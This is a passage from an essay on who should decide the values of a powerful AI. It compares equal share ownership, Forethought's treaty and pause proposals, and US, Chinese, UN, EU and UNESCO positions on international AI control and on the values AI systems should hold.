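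If an AI company were worth $1 trillion, an equal share for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost about $120 per person. That is roughly half a day's pay for a typical full-time American worker, but forty days' total spending for someone living on $3 a day, who would have to pay before knowing whether the company would succeed.

Actual share ownership is far from equal. Norway's government fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies on behalf of about 0.07% of the world's people. If ownership of AI companies followed the same pattern, each Norwegian would own about 22 times an equal share through the fund alone.

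One advantage of open investment over counting states is that a person can buy a share whether or not her government approves of her views. A Burmese exile could hold one while two governments argued over Myanmar's seat. But a ruler can ban his citizens from investing abroad, and he can have a state fund buy shares in their name and vote as he likes. Even ordinary investors often leave their votes to their pension managers.

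Owning a share is also a weak way to influence which values an AI is given. Shareholders elect directors and receive profits, but the host country's law can overrule both shareholders and directors. If most shareholders cared only about returns, the directors might choose whatever values sold best. A shareholder in Kenya would receive part of the profits, which is valuable in itself, but the AI's values would not be based on her wishes.

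Forethought's draft treaty comes closer to addressing whose interests the AI's values should include. Its members would vote on constraints on the AI's written principles, and these constraints should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. This requirement excludes the worst cases, but it doesn't choose persons, states or populations as the unit of equal inclusion, and an AI that served only the nine founders would satisfy it.

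Another Forethought proposal in the same series is for a world that reaches the threshold without any plan. Once AI passed an agreed level of capability, the United States would pause its most advanced development for one month and invite other nations to draft treaties. A month is very little time to consult people. The delegates would almost certainly be governments, and they would first need a voting rule.

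### What governments have said about control

American officials rejected a global authority over AI long before anyone had to decide how to divide its votes. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, which China and India signed. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

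This is a serious obstacle for Forethought's plan, even though the United States would hold 52% of the votes, because the plan's purpose is to let partners block a few American decisions. Forethought replies that positions could change suddenly if leaders came to believe that AGI was near. It lists reasons for the United States to share control, such as sharing costs, recruiting foreign researchers and securing its supply of chips. It also lists threats other countries could make, from withholding chipmaking machines to attacking data centres. Forethought concedes that many of these demands are very unlikely today. The threats would be most credible if leaders expected an explosion in AI capabilities, but Forethought thinks they probably won't.

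China's government has called for equality between states. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Li's announcement did not include a voting rule.

China gives up very little by supporting equal rights to develop AI. Giving every country equal weight in an AI's values would cut China's share from 17%, its share of world population, to 0.5%, and the 2023 initiative doesn't commit it to that. The phrase "whatever their social system" also protects the government's claim to speak for its citizens. If Chinese negotiators had to choose a weighting rule, one that weighted countries by population and let governments speak for their citizens would suit them much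 better than equal weight per country.

The United Nations has created two bodies that use different units of inclusion. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 established a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than delegates, and no more than two may share a nationality. If seats were allocated by population, India and China would have seven each. With only 40 seats, most countries cannot have a member on the panel.

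Neither body can bind a government, and the resolution limits both to non-military uses of AI. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies. This fits the pattern in earlier treaties. The panel could still help designers of a value target, for instance by judging whether a method for working out people's wishes does what its builders claim.

### Whose values, according to governments

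Governments have said more about the values of AI systems inside their own borders. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The state thus decides which values these services must uphold on behalf of 1.4 billion people. If a company privately surveyed Chinese users and found that many wanted open criticism of the Communist Party, it could not lawfully build a chatbot that provided it.

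In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. The administration's AI plan, released that month, also called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. These measures treat political influence on an AI as a danger, at least when it comes from an opponent. But neutrality doesn't determine what an AI should do when it must act and people want different things. Somebody in the government also has to judge which models are neutral.

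The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on rights. It aims to promote "human-centric" AI and to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's charter. Those rights belong to individuals, and many protect foreigners as well as citizens. They limit what an AI may do to people but don't give them a say in what it should aim for.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has the widest support of these texts. All 193 countries then in UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation asks governments to protect human dignity, human rights and diversity throughout an AI system's life. States agreed to it with persons as the objects of concern, a combination that Pogge's cosmopolitanism allows.

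None of these laws and declarations specifies whose wishes a superintelligence should start from, or how much an Indian's wishes should count against a Tuvaluan's. They were mostly written for chatbots, hiring software and other systems that governments can ban or correct. A government that wanted to apply them to an AI with permanent values would have to decide whether "all countries" or "human dignity" takes priority when a ruler and his citizens disagree.
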